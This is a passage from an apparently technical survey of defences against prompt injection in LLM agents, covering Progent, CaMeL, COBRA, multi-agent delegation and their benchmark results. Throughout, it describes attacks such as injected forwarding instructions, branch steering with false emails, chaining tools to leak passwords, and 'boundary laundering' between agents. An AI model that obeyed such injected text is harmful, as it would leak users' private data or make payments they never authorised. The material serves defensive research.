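To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and requires approval. Replacing the manager's address with the outsider's counts as an expansion, even though the new policy allows no more recipients than the old one.

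In the example, Alice's list leads the model to propose an expansion that adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrowing that limits posts to that name. The agent then reads an email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion.

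Narrowing a policy is safe to automate because every call that the monitor blocked before stays blocked, whoever prompted the change. An attacker who triggers a narrowing can still stop the agent from finishing its work or exploit a policy that was already too broad. For example, if the agent may post to anyone on Slack, a forged result could restrict it to posting to the attacker.

Widening has no such safeguard. Alice's list and the stranger's injection both arrive as email, and both call for tools the policy does not yet allow. The solver can determine that the set of allowed calls has grown, but not whether the user would want that. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates information that may inform a decision from authority to make it. For example, a trusted directory may supply the manager's address, but a retrieved document cannot approve sending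 the summary to someone else. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its limits. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver is careful.

### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write its policies. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Benign utility stayed close to the undefended agent's on both benchmarks.

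These runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o writes rules. Freezing the first policy gave an attack success rate of 2.5%. Having a person review the first policy and every expansion gave 0%, although this assumes a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have little to read. Injections aimed at the policy writer, such as a line telling it to permit the attacker's tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

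AgentDojo is an easy test for this kind of defence, however. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 user tasks that require the agent to revise its plan in light of what it finds. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark do, and those tasks involve more tools and about twice as many steps. They tested Progent with four models:

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, Progent | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, Progent |
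|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

Attacks rarely succeeded, but the agents also failed at most of their legitimate work. When there were many tools, the policy writer withheld some that the task would need, and these errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. The researchers chose older models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack text. Current models may well write better policies.

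### From language to rules

What would a correct policy be? *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that the written intent and the formal policy must agree on every decision. Let $N(s,a)$ be the verdict of the written intent on action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a)$ the verdict of the formal policy. Then the requirement is

$$N(s,a) = P(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every reachable state } s.$$

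A computer can evaluate the right-hand side, but it can't reliably evaluate the left because ordinary language is ambiguous. Any automatic check of whether the two sides agree will therefore sometimes be wrong. The paper divides this difficulty into three open problems.

One is grounding, which means deciding what the words refer to. Consider the instruction "Do not share anything sensitive about Project X with outsiders." To turn this into a rule, someone must decide whether a completion date is sensitive and whether a contractor with a company address is an outsider. The instruction doesn't answer either question, so two careful people could write different rules from it.

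Once the terms have fixed meanings, the rules still have to be checked against the written policy. Restricting the form of the rules makes this easier. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the language model only fills in a template, which a conventional compiler turns into a rule. The system then translates each rule back into ordinary language and compares it with the original sentence. The extracted rules were faithful for 95.7% of sentences, compared with at most 90.3% for the other methods tested. Palumbo and colleagues use a similar check for FORGE, in which the model that describes a rule cannot see the sentence it came from. They acknowledge that their evaluation measures agreement with a model's reading of the policy, not with an independent human specification.

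The last problem is to bound the divergence that remains. The back-translation check found 26 of 31 real errors, which leaves five wrong rules that a monitor would enforce as written. The detection rate doesn't show which actions those errors affect, and an attacker needs only one that is exploitable. An ideal translator would guarantee a limit on the divergence and be able to revise the policy as the task develops.

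Drafting rules is now cheap. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. Every rule compiled, but a rule that compiles can still permit the wrong thing. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also runs automated tests on each generated policy, but does not treat passing them as proof that the policy matches the original intent.

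### Who writes the rules

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, want people to write the policy over a finite list of actions and ordinary software to enforce it, so that persuasive text cannot change it. They concede that such a policy is hard to design and that conservative rules will sometimes block legitimate work. Developers and administrators can write rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on sending payroll files outside the company, but they cannot know in advance who should receive a particular summary. Progent therefore checks the developers' and administrators' fixed rules first, and a task-specific policy cannot allow anything those rules forbid.

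A model can draft the task's own rules from the request and then freeze them. An outsider's email cannot influence a policy written before the agent opened that email. Freezing also gives people one version to examine, which matters because repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules, as *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes. But a frozen policy cannot accommodate Alice's list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that it is somewhat circular for a model to write the policy that governs it, since a manipulated prompt could then obtain extra authority from the start. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids the circularity by having whoever starts the session declare its purpose. The software requires that purpose to fall within the session's existing permissions, so the purpose can only restrict them.

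Zhu and Wang propose a certificate of the user's intent. A server derives it from the user's message, ignoring attachments and tool results, and records in it the types of action requested, the resources involved and any limits. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate covers a single draft entry for that amount, and a call that enters 2,350 fails. The certificate expires after a set time or once the action is complete. It can only remove permissions the agent already has, so a badly written certificate may fail to narrow the agent's authority but cannot extend it.

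Writing accurate certificates was difficult. On tasks that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, three open-weight models identified the type of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts and executed none. The lack of unsafe executions is weak evidence of a usable defence, because none of the 108 legitimate trials finished without human review either. Of those, 36 produced a draft for someone to review and 67 ended in a malformed tool call. Rescoring the recorded runs with stricter limits removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but also reduced the share of legitimate trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%.

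*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) binds permission even more tightly, to one exact action that the agent can perform once. This prevents the agent from reusing an approval or changing the action afterwards. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The grant does not establish that the recorded intent is what the user meant.

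### Approval prompts

The remaining option is to ask the user, who knows what the request meant. This works if the prompt shows what matters and the user reads it.

Users often approve an agent's actions without reading the permission prompt carefully. Of the 16 participants in the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains.

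People who see too many prompts stop considering them, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Attackers can exploit this with a flood of plausible requests, which Zhu and Wang list among the threats to their system.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone configured the sandbox correctly. *Options, Not Clicks* also tests a system called ConLeash, which limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary such as one folder, whereas the ordinary button grants unrestricted use of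 the tool. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash, but each approval granted less access.

Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that splits a large payment into small ones. When the policy set no limit on the total, it allowed each small payment without a prompt, and the attack always succeeded. Adding a limit stopped the attack every time. Even a user who reads every prompt therefore depends on whoever wrote the rules for when to prompt.

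## Control-flow integrity: fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Most of the rules described so far apply to a single call, sometimes taking into account what came before it, whereas control-flow integrity restricts the whole sequence of steps. In ordinary software, the compiled code contains the legitimate sequences. An agent has no such code, so they must come from another source, and the quality of that source limits the protection.

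### Allowed jumps in a compiled program

A running program keeps many of the addresses it will jump to in the same memory as its data. An attacker who can overwrite that memory, for example by overflowing a buffer, can change an address and send execution somewhere the programmer never intended. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed a defence that restricts the jumps instead of trying to prevent the overwriting.

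The control-flow integrity tool analyses the compiled program and builds a control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and each arrow is a permitted jump. Most jumps have their destination written into the instruction, so the tool can verify them once, before the program runs. The rest take their destination from a value computed at run time. For these, the tool places an identifying number at each permitted destination and inserts a check just before the jump. The check halts the program if the number at the destination is wrong.

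Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function that sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It calls a general `sort` routine twice, once with the comparison function `lt` ("less than") and once with `gt` ("greater than"). The tool marks both comparison functions with the number 17, and `sort` checks for 17 before it jumps. An attacker who overwrites the comparison function's address can't send execution to a function that lacks this number, but can still swap `lt` for `gt`, because the control-flow graph permits both.

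The design assumes an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. It relies on three conditions: the program cannot modify its own code, the processor does not execute data, and the identifying numbers appear nowhere else in the code. Abadi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified machine that meets these conditions, the attacker cannot make the program leave its control-flow graph. On standard benchmarks, the checks made programs 16% slower on average and 45% slower in the worst case.

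They also examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that the checks would have stopped nearly all of them, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks, which made a server misread a web address and launch a command shell. The server had a legitimate path for launching programs, so these attacks stayed within the control-flow graph.

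### A plan in place of the graph

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapt the idea to agents by treating tool calls as the steps to control. They define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. In symbols, let $u$ be the request, $d$ the trusted descriptions and $r_i$ the result of step $i$. Then the plan $\pi$ and the next call $a_{k+1}$ are

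$$\pi = \mathrm{Plan}(u, d), \qquad a_{k+1} = \pi(r_1, \ldots, r_k).$$

A stranger's text can appear among the results $r_i$, but it never reaches the step that writes the plan.

The definition restricts where the plan comes from but not how much the plan may depend on the results. For example, a plan could have a model read the latest email and then call whichever tool the model selects. This plan would satisfy the definition but would prevent almost no attacks. A useful plan must contain few paths, just as a precise control-flow graph of a compiled program stops more attacks than a crude one.

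The tool that Abadi and colleagues built errs towards permitting too many jumps, so a correct program should not trigger a false alarm. An agent's plan can err in either direction, because it comes from a model's interpretation of the user's request. It can include a step the user didn't want, or omit one that the task turns out to need.

### CaMeL on the Project X task

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on a two-model pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted text and has no tools.

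As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, the planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the environment, and writes a program in Python. For the Project X task, the program could look like this in simplified form:

```
emails  = read_emails(subject="Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails.", emails)
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
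```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the emails and stores their text in the variable `emails`. The planning model never sees this text. The interpreter passes it to the quarantined model and stores the reply in `summary`. It then sends the summary to the address that the planning model wrote into the program before the interpreter fetched any email.

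Even if the outsider's email takes over the quarantined model completely, that model can only return text. If it returns "forward the top message to this address", the interpreter puts that sentence in the summary it emails to the manager. No line of the program forwards messages, and nothing in the emails can add one, because the planner has already finished writing the program.

This program restricts the agent more tightly than a list of permitted tools would. A rule that allows reading and sending email lets an agent do both any number of times and in any order, whereas this program reads once and sends once. CaMeL relies on the planner to write a sensible program and the interpreter to run it faithfully, but the guarantee holds even if the quarantined model can't be trusted.

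Two of the three conditions for compiled programs have rough counterparts here. Nothing may rewrite the plan once it is running, and the planner must never receive tool results as instructions. Identifying numbers are unnecessary because the interpreter runs the plan directly. The rule about tool results is easy to break by accident, for example when one agent puts text from an email into its request to another agent, whose planner then reads that text as trusted.

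Planning without seeing the data also requires better tool documentation. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the structure of the result by looking at it, but the planner has to write code that handles the result before it exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their tests. They consider this a modest amount of work that developers do once per set of tools.

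### Learned paths and signed steps

A plan can come from sources other than a model's reading of the request. Abadi and colleagues noted that a control-flow graph could also come from watching a program run or from an explicit security policy, and researchers have tried both approaches with agents.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns the graph from past behaviour. The system records an agent during a staging period in which people give it only legitimate work. It then draws an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. In one application, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads some of them and then searches the web, so that sequence becomes a permitted path. The system also groups the inputs each tool received and derives rules from them, such as patterns for file names, limits on length and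 permitted hours of the day. At run time, it raises an alert and can stop the agent if a call leaves the graph or breaks a rule.

The evaluation used two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 staging runs for each. The system caught 18 of 20 inputs designed to cause a violation. Of 80 legitimate inputs, 14 did not go through. The system wrongly rejected 8 and flagged another 6 because the underlying model, GPT-4.1, made something up, such as the name of a nonexistent file. Twenty attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate with any precision, and the researchers wrote those attacks themselves.

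The learned rules can be looser than they look. Policies learned from 10 runs accepted practically any text. The paper's example rule for reading files, learned from more data, is meant to restrict the agent to two folders, but the pattern as printed also permits any text file whose path contains no spaces. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that generalising too far weakens the policy and that generalising too little blocks rare but valid inputs.

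A more basic limitation is that a learned graph describes the agent's job, not the current request. If an earlier user asked the agent to read mail and then send some, the graph allows that sequence for everyone afterwards. In the Project X attack, the graph would permit the call that forwards mail to the outsider, and only a learned pattern for recipients could stop it. An attack during the staging period would also become permitted behaviour, so Abaev and colleagues have to assume there was none. The advantage is that the agent can choose its next step after reading a document, as long as an earlier run took the same path.

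A stricter alternative is to set an explicit policy. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes a system in which an organisation's staff approve the steps of a workflow in advance with a digital signature. Each step contains a cryptographic hash that commits it to the next, so one signature at the start protects the entire sequence. At run time, the system releases one step at a time and refuses any tool call that does not match it. In tests on AgentDojo and other benchmarks, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. The method suits tasks whose steps are known beforehand, such as a monthly financial report. The paper explicitly excludes agents that choose their tools freely as they work.

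### Authority for each call

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes another approach, which doesn't fix the plan in advance. The model can read hostile text and propose any call, and the system then checks where the authority for that call comes from.

A software gate checks each proposed action for three kinds of authority. Each sensitive field, such as the tool, the recipient or the file path, must come from a source that the policy accepts for that field. Content that the receiving system will act on, such as a code change, needs approval for its exact effect. The call itself needs a single-use permission, which also covers how often it may repeat. The gate records the proposed action in a manifest, and all three approvals must refer to that manifest. If anything in the action changes afterwards, the approvals no longer match and the call fails.

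Suppose an agent reads the log of a failed software build, which an attacker may have influenced. The log contains the name of the file that caused the failure, which the agent needs to do its job. Trusted code can check that the name is a valid path in the project and release it for use only in the `file_path` field. Text from the log can't be used to select a database tool, mark a change as approved or grant the agent another attempt. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for the problem this restriction is meant to prevent, in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up determining decisions.

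In 400 trials with coding agents, the system completed 231 tasks safely, and no action ran without all three approvals. Of the other 169 trials, 73 produced output the software could not parse, 61 proposed changes the gate did not authorise, and 35 ran but failed the task. On AgentDojo, the gate admitted 204 actions, again with no violations. When Santos-Grueiro instead checked only that calls were well formed, on a separate set of 192 cases, every unauthorised action went through.

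The absence of violations shows that the gate applied its rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules were right. Writing those rules takes a lot of work. Policies for 24 types of action covered 149 fields, and a first audit found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious. The mistakes included accepting approvals written in ordinary language, which an attacker can write. Santos-Grueiro fixed the mistakes before the final evaluation, but anyone who writes a new policy could make similar ones.

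This approach gives the agent more freedom than a plan does in how it reaches an action, but requires more justification for the action itself. It also doesn't require a planner to have foreseen the action.

### When untrusted data picks the branch

A plan often has to contain a choice. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay an invoice if the supplier's emails confirm delivery and to send a reminder if they don't. The plan has two branches, and the quarantined model's answer selects one. An outsider can trigger the payment by writing a convincing email about a delivery that never happened. The email doesn't need to contain an instruction, and the agent still follows its plan.

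This attack is called branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified it in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake button can lead the model that reads the screen to report something false, and the interpreter then follows a valid path that suits the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count this as a violation of control-flow integrity, because the attacker only chooses among paths that the planner wrote. This is consistent with the original idea, since swapping `lt` for `gt` in the sorting program doesn't violate control-flow integrity either.

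That definition is reasonable, but it leaves many openings for attack when plans have many branches. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, plans for computer-use agents need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses, such as steps for handling a window that fails to open. An attacker might steer the agent through any of these fallbacks.

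*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) therefore adds a second requirement, data-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data must not determine which branch the agent takes or supply the critical values for its actions. Before the agent sees any web page, the paper's system, COBRA, still writes the plan, but it also limits which sites, tools and values each branch may use. If the task needs a critical value that neither the request nor an approved source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it while writing the plan. Software between the agent and the network then checks each web request and tool call against the current branch's limits.

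In the invoice example, COBRA could restrict the payment branch to the supplier's known account and the amount on the user's order. A false email might still trigger a payment within those limits. Some of this risk comes from the request itself, because the user asked for a decision based on the emails, and a human assistant could fall for the same false email.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks, mostly to test attacks of this kind. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against one with an advance plan but no limits on its branches. With COBRA, none succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the planned agent's performance on legitimate tasks. The 0% is less impressive than it sounds because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, so it mainly tests whether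 COBRA enforces its limits. The attackers also could not see the plan or adapt to it. The 89.5% is more informative because it shows that an advance plan does little by itself when the attack consists of false information.

### Allowed calls with harmful arguments

The Nimda worm showed that a permitted step can do damage if its input is bad, and agents have the same weakness. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to "whoever is leading the project", the planner cannot write an address into the program, so it has to let the quarantined model supply one. That model may take the address from the outsider's email. If it does, the agent calls the right tool at the right time but sends private mail to the attacker.

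CaMeL handles this with a second mechanism, which tracks where each value came from and applies a policy before each call. A policy could block emails that send private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. This protection comes from labels on the data, not from the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues explicitly separate the two by defining control-flow integrity as the security CaMeL still provides when the policy is empty.

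How well limits on arguments work depends on how much information the enforcing software has about each action. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. In one case, the user wants to comment on a GitLab issue, and injected text tells the agent to install a key that grants access to a code repository on the same site. When COBRA had only a list of the sites the task required, all 14 attacks that stayed within a permitted site succeeded. When it also had a list of each site's operations and their fields, it blocked all 14, along with 5 attacks that used other sites. Few websites publish such a list. Zingrillo and colleagues generated some by automated crawling, and without human correction, these lists included every operation needed for about 70% of the tasks.

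Some harmful values never appear in a form software can check. An online shop may send only an item number when the user pays, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one. In 13 of 1,223 attacks in another benchmark, the malicious call was identical to the legitimate one, and the harm happened inside the server that received the call.

A fixed plan also would not prevent the false completion date for Project X, because the plan and recipient are correct and the summary is exactly the kind of content the user wanted. No graph of permitted calls could ensure that the model's conclusions about the content are sound. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this property judgment integrity and notes that systems such as CaMeL do not enforce it, although they constrain tool calls and their arguments.

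### When the next step is in the document

Control-flow integrity has always been awkward to apply to programs that create new code as they run. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2005 but considered it tolerable because most software was "rather static". The difficulty is common with agents. For example, a planner that isn't allowed to read Alice's to-do email can't write down the steps listed in it.

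Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the legitimate tasks CaMeL agents failed had the same general problem. The need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result, and the plan had no path for it. An ordinary agent would have made the extra call.

Tests of Zingrillo and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters on a computer screen, where an agent can rarely predict what it will see. They gave COBRA and an ordinary step-by-step agent the same 361 tasks, with up to five attempts at each:

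| Models | Step-by-step agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in every role | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The first two rows are fair comparisons, and in them planning in advance scores 12 to 17 percentage points lower than working step by step. COBRA does better in the last row, but it gets help from a much stronger model that the step-by-step agent lacks.

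Writing more contingencies into the plan can recover some of the loss. Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans for each task and merge them. COBRA had previously needed more than one attempt to complete 55 tasks, and the merged plan completed 27 of these on the first attempt. But more contingencies also create more branches that an attacker could steer the agent towards.

The planner could instead read the document and continue from there, but a person would have to approve the new steps because software can't distinguish Alice's list from the stranger's injection. Widening a Progent policy has the same problem. Santos-Grueiro's gate doesn't avoid it either, because Alice's email could supply a name or a date but couldn't authorise a new tool unless the policy already allowed that tool for the task.

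### Permitted pieces, forbidden effect

Return-oriented programming gets around W⊕X by reusing code already in memory. The attacker finds short fragments of legitimate code that each end in a return instruction, then overwrites the stored return addresses so that the fragments run one after another. Each fragment is harmless on its own, but together they can do almost anything. Control-flow integrity was effective against this attack because the attack depends on jumps that are not in the program's control-flow graph.

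*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) draws a parallel with tools. One tool reads a project's settings and writes a report, and another sends reports to a web address. Neither is malicious, and each is safe by itself, but an agent that uses them in turn may send out a password from the settings. The tools are connected only by a file that one writes and the other reads, and neither calls the other.

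On 360 such tasks, undefended agents based on three of Google's Gemini models carried out between 72.9% and 84.5% of the harmful combinations. Five scanners that inspect tools one at a time inevitably detected none of them, since nothing was wrong with any individual tool. The result still shows that approving tools separately cannot rule out harmful combinations.

Control-flow integrity can detect return-oriented programming because the attack forces the processor to jump to places the programmer never intended. This check doesn't carry over directly to agents, because an agent that calls two tools in a row uses both as their developers intended. Any order of calls is legitimate unless a plan restricts it.

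A plan written from the user's request would stop many of these combinations, because an injection could not add the second tool. It would not help if the request itself called for both tools. Shah and Kathrotia include cases in which a routine work order asks the agent to check the settings, compile a report and post it. Such an order may come from an outsider's support ticket that a developer pasted into the agent. The planner would then treat the outsider's text as the trusted request and write the harmful sequence into the plan. To block it, the defence has to detect that the report contains a password. Their system does this by tracking data from one tool to the next, and it also limits the agent to one tool's permissions at a time. With this system, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 98% of ordinary development tasks.

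## Why a safe plan in one agent does not protect several

An outsider's text can become an agent's trusted request even if no developer pastes it in, because agents also pass work to one another.

Developers increasingly split work between several agents. An orchestrator takes the user's request and passes parts of it to sub-agents that each have a few tools, such as one for a database and one for messages. The orchestrator calls a sub-agent like any other tool, sending a request in ordinary language and getting text back, and the sub-agent treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied such systems arranged as a tree, in which every agent below the orchestrator has exactly one parent.

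### Data in one agent, a request in the next

They built such a system from three CaMeL agents based on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send both email and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email those details to an outside address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's program was:

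```
info    = database_agent("Get the job applicants' details.")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this.", info)
notification_agent("Send Julie this on Slack: " + summary)
```

The planted instruction never reached the planners of the database agent or the orchestrator, so both agents followed the same plans with the attack as without it.

The last line causes the problem by joining the summary, which now contains the planted text, to a real instruction and sending both to the notification agent as one string. That agent's planner has to read its request to plan, so it read the attacker's sentence as if it came from the user. The planner then added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

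All three agents followed plans derived from the requests they received, so each had control-flow integrity. The system as a whole lacked it, because text in a database had added a tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In the OMNI-Leak attack, text in a public database leads the database agent itself to query a private one. The attack failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents. Five trials are very few, but CaMeL's design also gives reason to expect this result, because the planner that would have to add the private query never reads the public data.

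A similar route exists in at least one commercial product. The security firm AppOmni tested ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose default settings let agents on the same team call each other. A user with few permissions wrote a ticket telling any agent that read it to copy another ticket's contents into it, and to find a more capable agent if necessary. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, a second agent made the copy using the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended agents to work this way. These agents had no protected plans, so the test doesn't show whether CaMeL's protection carries over from one agent to several.

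### The composition proof

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. Take any tree of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. Under what they call the expressivity assumption, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has that property. The assumption has two parts, which can be called reporting and forwarding:

- **Reporting:** for any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result.
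- **Forwarding:** for any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call one, then call the other with arguments that depend on the result. Sub-agents count as tools, and the two tools may be the same.

Let $A$ be an agent with an untrusted tool $T$. The system has at least two agents, so $A$ has a child or a parent.

Suppose $A$ has a child $B$. By forwarding, some request makes $A$ call $T$, obtain a result $r$, and send $B$ an instruction $u_B(r)$ that depends on it. With $d_B$ for the trusted descriptions available to $B$, the child's plan is

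$$\pi_B = \mathrm{Plan}(u_B(r),\, d_B).$$

Control-flow integrity requires a plan that comes only from trusted information, and $r$ is untrusted.

Now suppose $A$ has a parent $P$ instead. By reporting, some request $q$ makes $A$ call $T$ and return the result. By forwarding, with $A$ as both tools, some request makes $P$ send $q$ to $A$ and then send $A$ another instruction that depends on the answer. So $A$'s next plan depends on untrusted data. For example, this happens when an orchestrator asks a mail agent for a supplier's latest message, then asks the same agent to find everything else on the subject the message mentions.

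The proof shows that some request exposes the system, so the system loses its guarantee. It does not show that every request exposes the system, or how often an attack would work, since a planner may read an injected sentence and ignore it.

It is reasonable to assume that sub-agents report, because most of them exist to return results. Assuming that they forward is nearly as reasonable when agents exchange free text, and the request about Julie requires it. But developers can build systems where agents exchange much less. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. A separate program gives the report to a fresh sub-agent with no permissions, asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault, and converts the reply into one of three words fixed in advance. Only that word reaches the agent that acts. Each call therefore passes at most $\log_2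 3 \approx 1.6$ bits from the report to the acting agent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. This protection is lost if the acting agent also opens the report.

In this case, the acting agent's next request can still depend on which word came back, so the forwarding assumption may hold as written. But Peters-Gill and colleagues count a choice between requests that the planner wrote in advance as branch steering, which their definition permits. Their proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than the one they state: that a result can carry text the planner did not foresee into the next request. Most useful delegation does involve such text, since three words are enough to sort a bug report but not to tell Julie about the applicants.

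### The same fault in ordinary software

Conventional programs fail in much the same way where separately protected parts meet. *Cross-Language Attacks* (Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, 2022) examines programs written partly in C and partly in Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory corruption. C code with control-flow integrity may let an attacker corrupt an address, but it checks the address before jumping to it. Rust code omits that check because the corruption could not happen in a program written only in Rust. In a mixed program, an attacker can corrupt an address through a bug in the C code and wait for the Rust code to jump there. Either protection would prevent the hijack if it covered the whole program.

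A CaMeL agent similarly relies on its request being trustworthy. That condition is reasonable when a person types the request, but it is false when another agent assembles the request from tool results, and nothing checks whether it holds.

Information-flow theorists studied this problem long before language models. One standard property, noninterference, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider observes. Two systems that each satisfy it can violate it once connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a property called restrictiveness that systems keep when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that systems also keep plain noninterference, as long as there is no feedback between them. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) found that a version used by many practical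 tools, which lets secrets affect whether a program makes progress, can fail when systems run side by side, while a stricter version that forbids this effect still holds.

Removing feedback between the agents would not solve the problem, because the parent-to-child half of the proof contains no loop. McCullough's approach is the more useful precedent. It places stricter requirements on each component so that the property still holds after the components are connected.

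### Separate channels for instructions and values

The repair proposed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-CaMeL, adds a requirement on the agent that sends a request. Each call to another agent has one channel for the instruction and another for values:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the supplied summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only the message. It writes a program that, when run, fetches the summary by name and posts it to Julie. The attacker's sentence may still appear in the Slack message to Julie, but it can no longer add a tool call.

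The parent's planner has instructions to use the channels this way, but security does not depend on the planner following them. The interpreter tracks which values came from tools and blocks any call whose message depends on such a value. It also keeps the labels on values as they pass between agents, so a policy about who may receive private data can still apply several agents later.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the simpler approach of telling the receiving model where each piece of text came from and letting it judge. In its tests, models decided whether to take a protected action, such as a payment, based on another agent's claim. When a verified identity was added to a false claim, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the action 0% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 98.3%. Adding the identity lowered Nemotron 3 Super's rate from 50% to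 0%, but it also made the model much less willing to act on true claims, so the model had become more cautious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. In separate tests with invalid approvals, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in just over half of trials. A deterministic check at the tool blocked every request, but a false claim would still pass that check if someone with signing authority were compromised.

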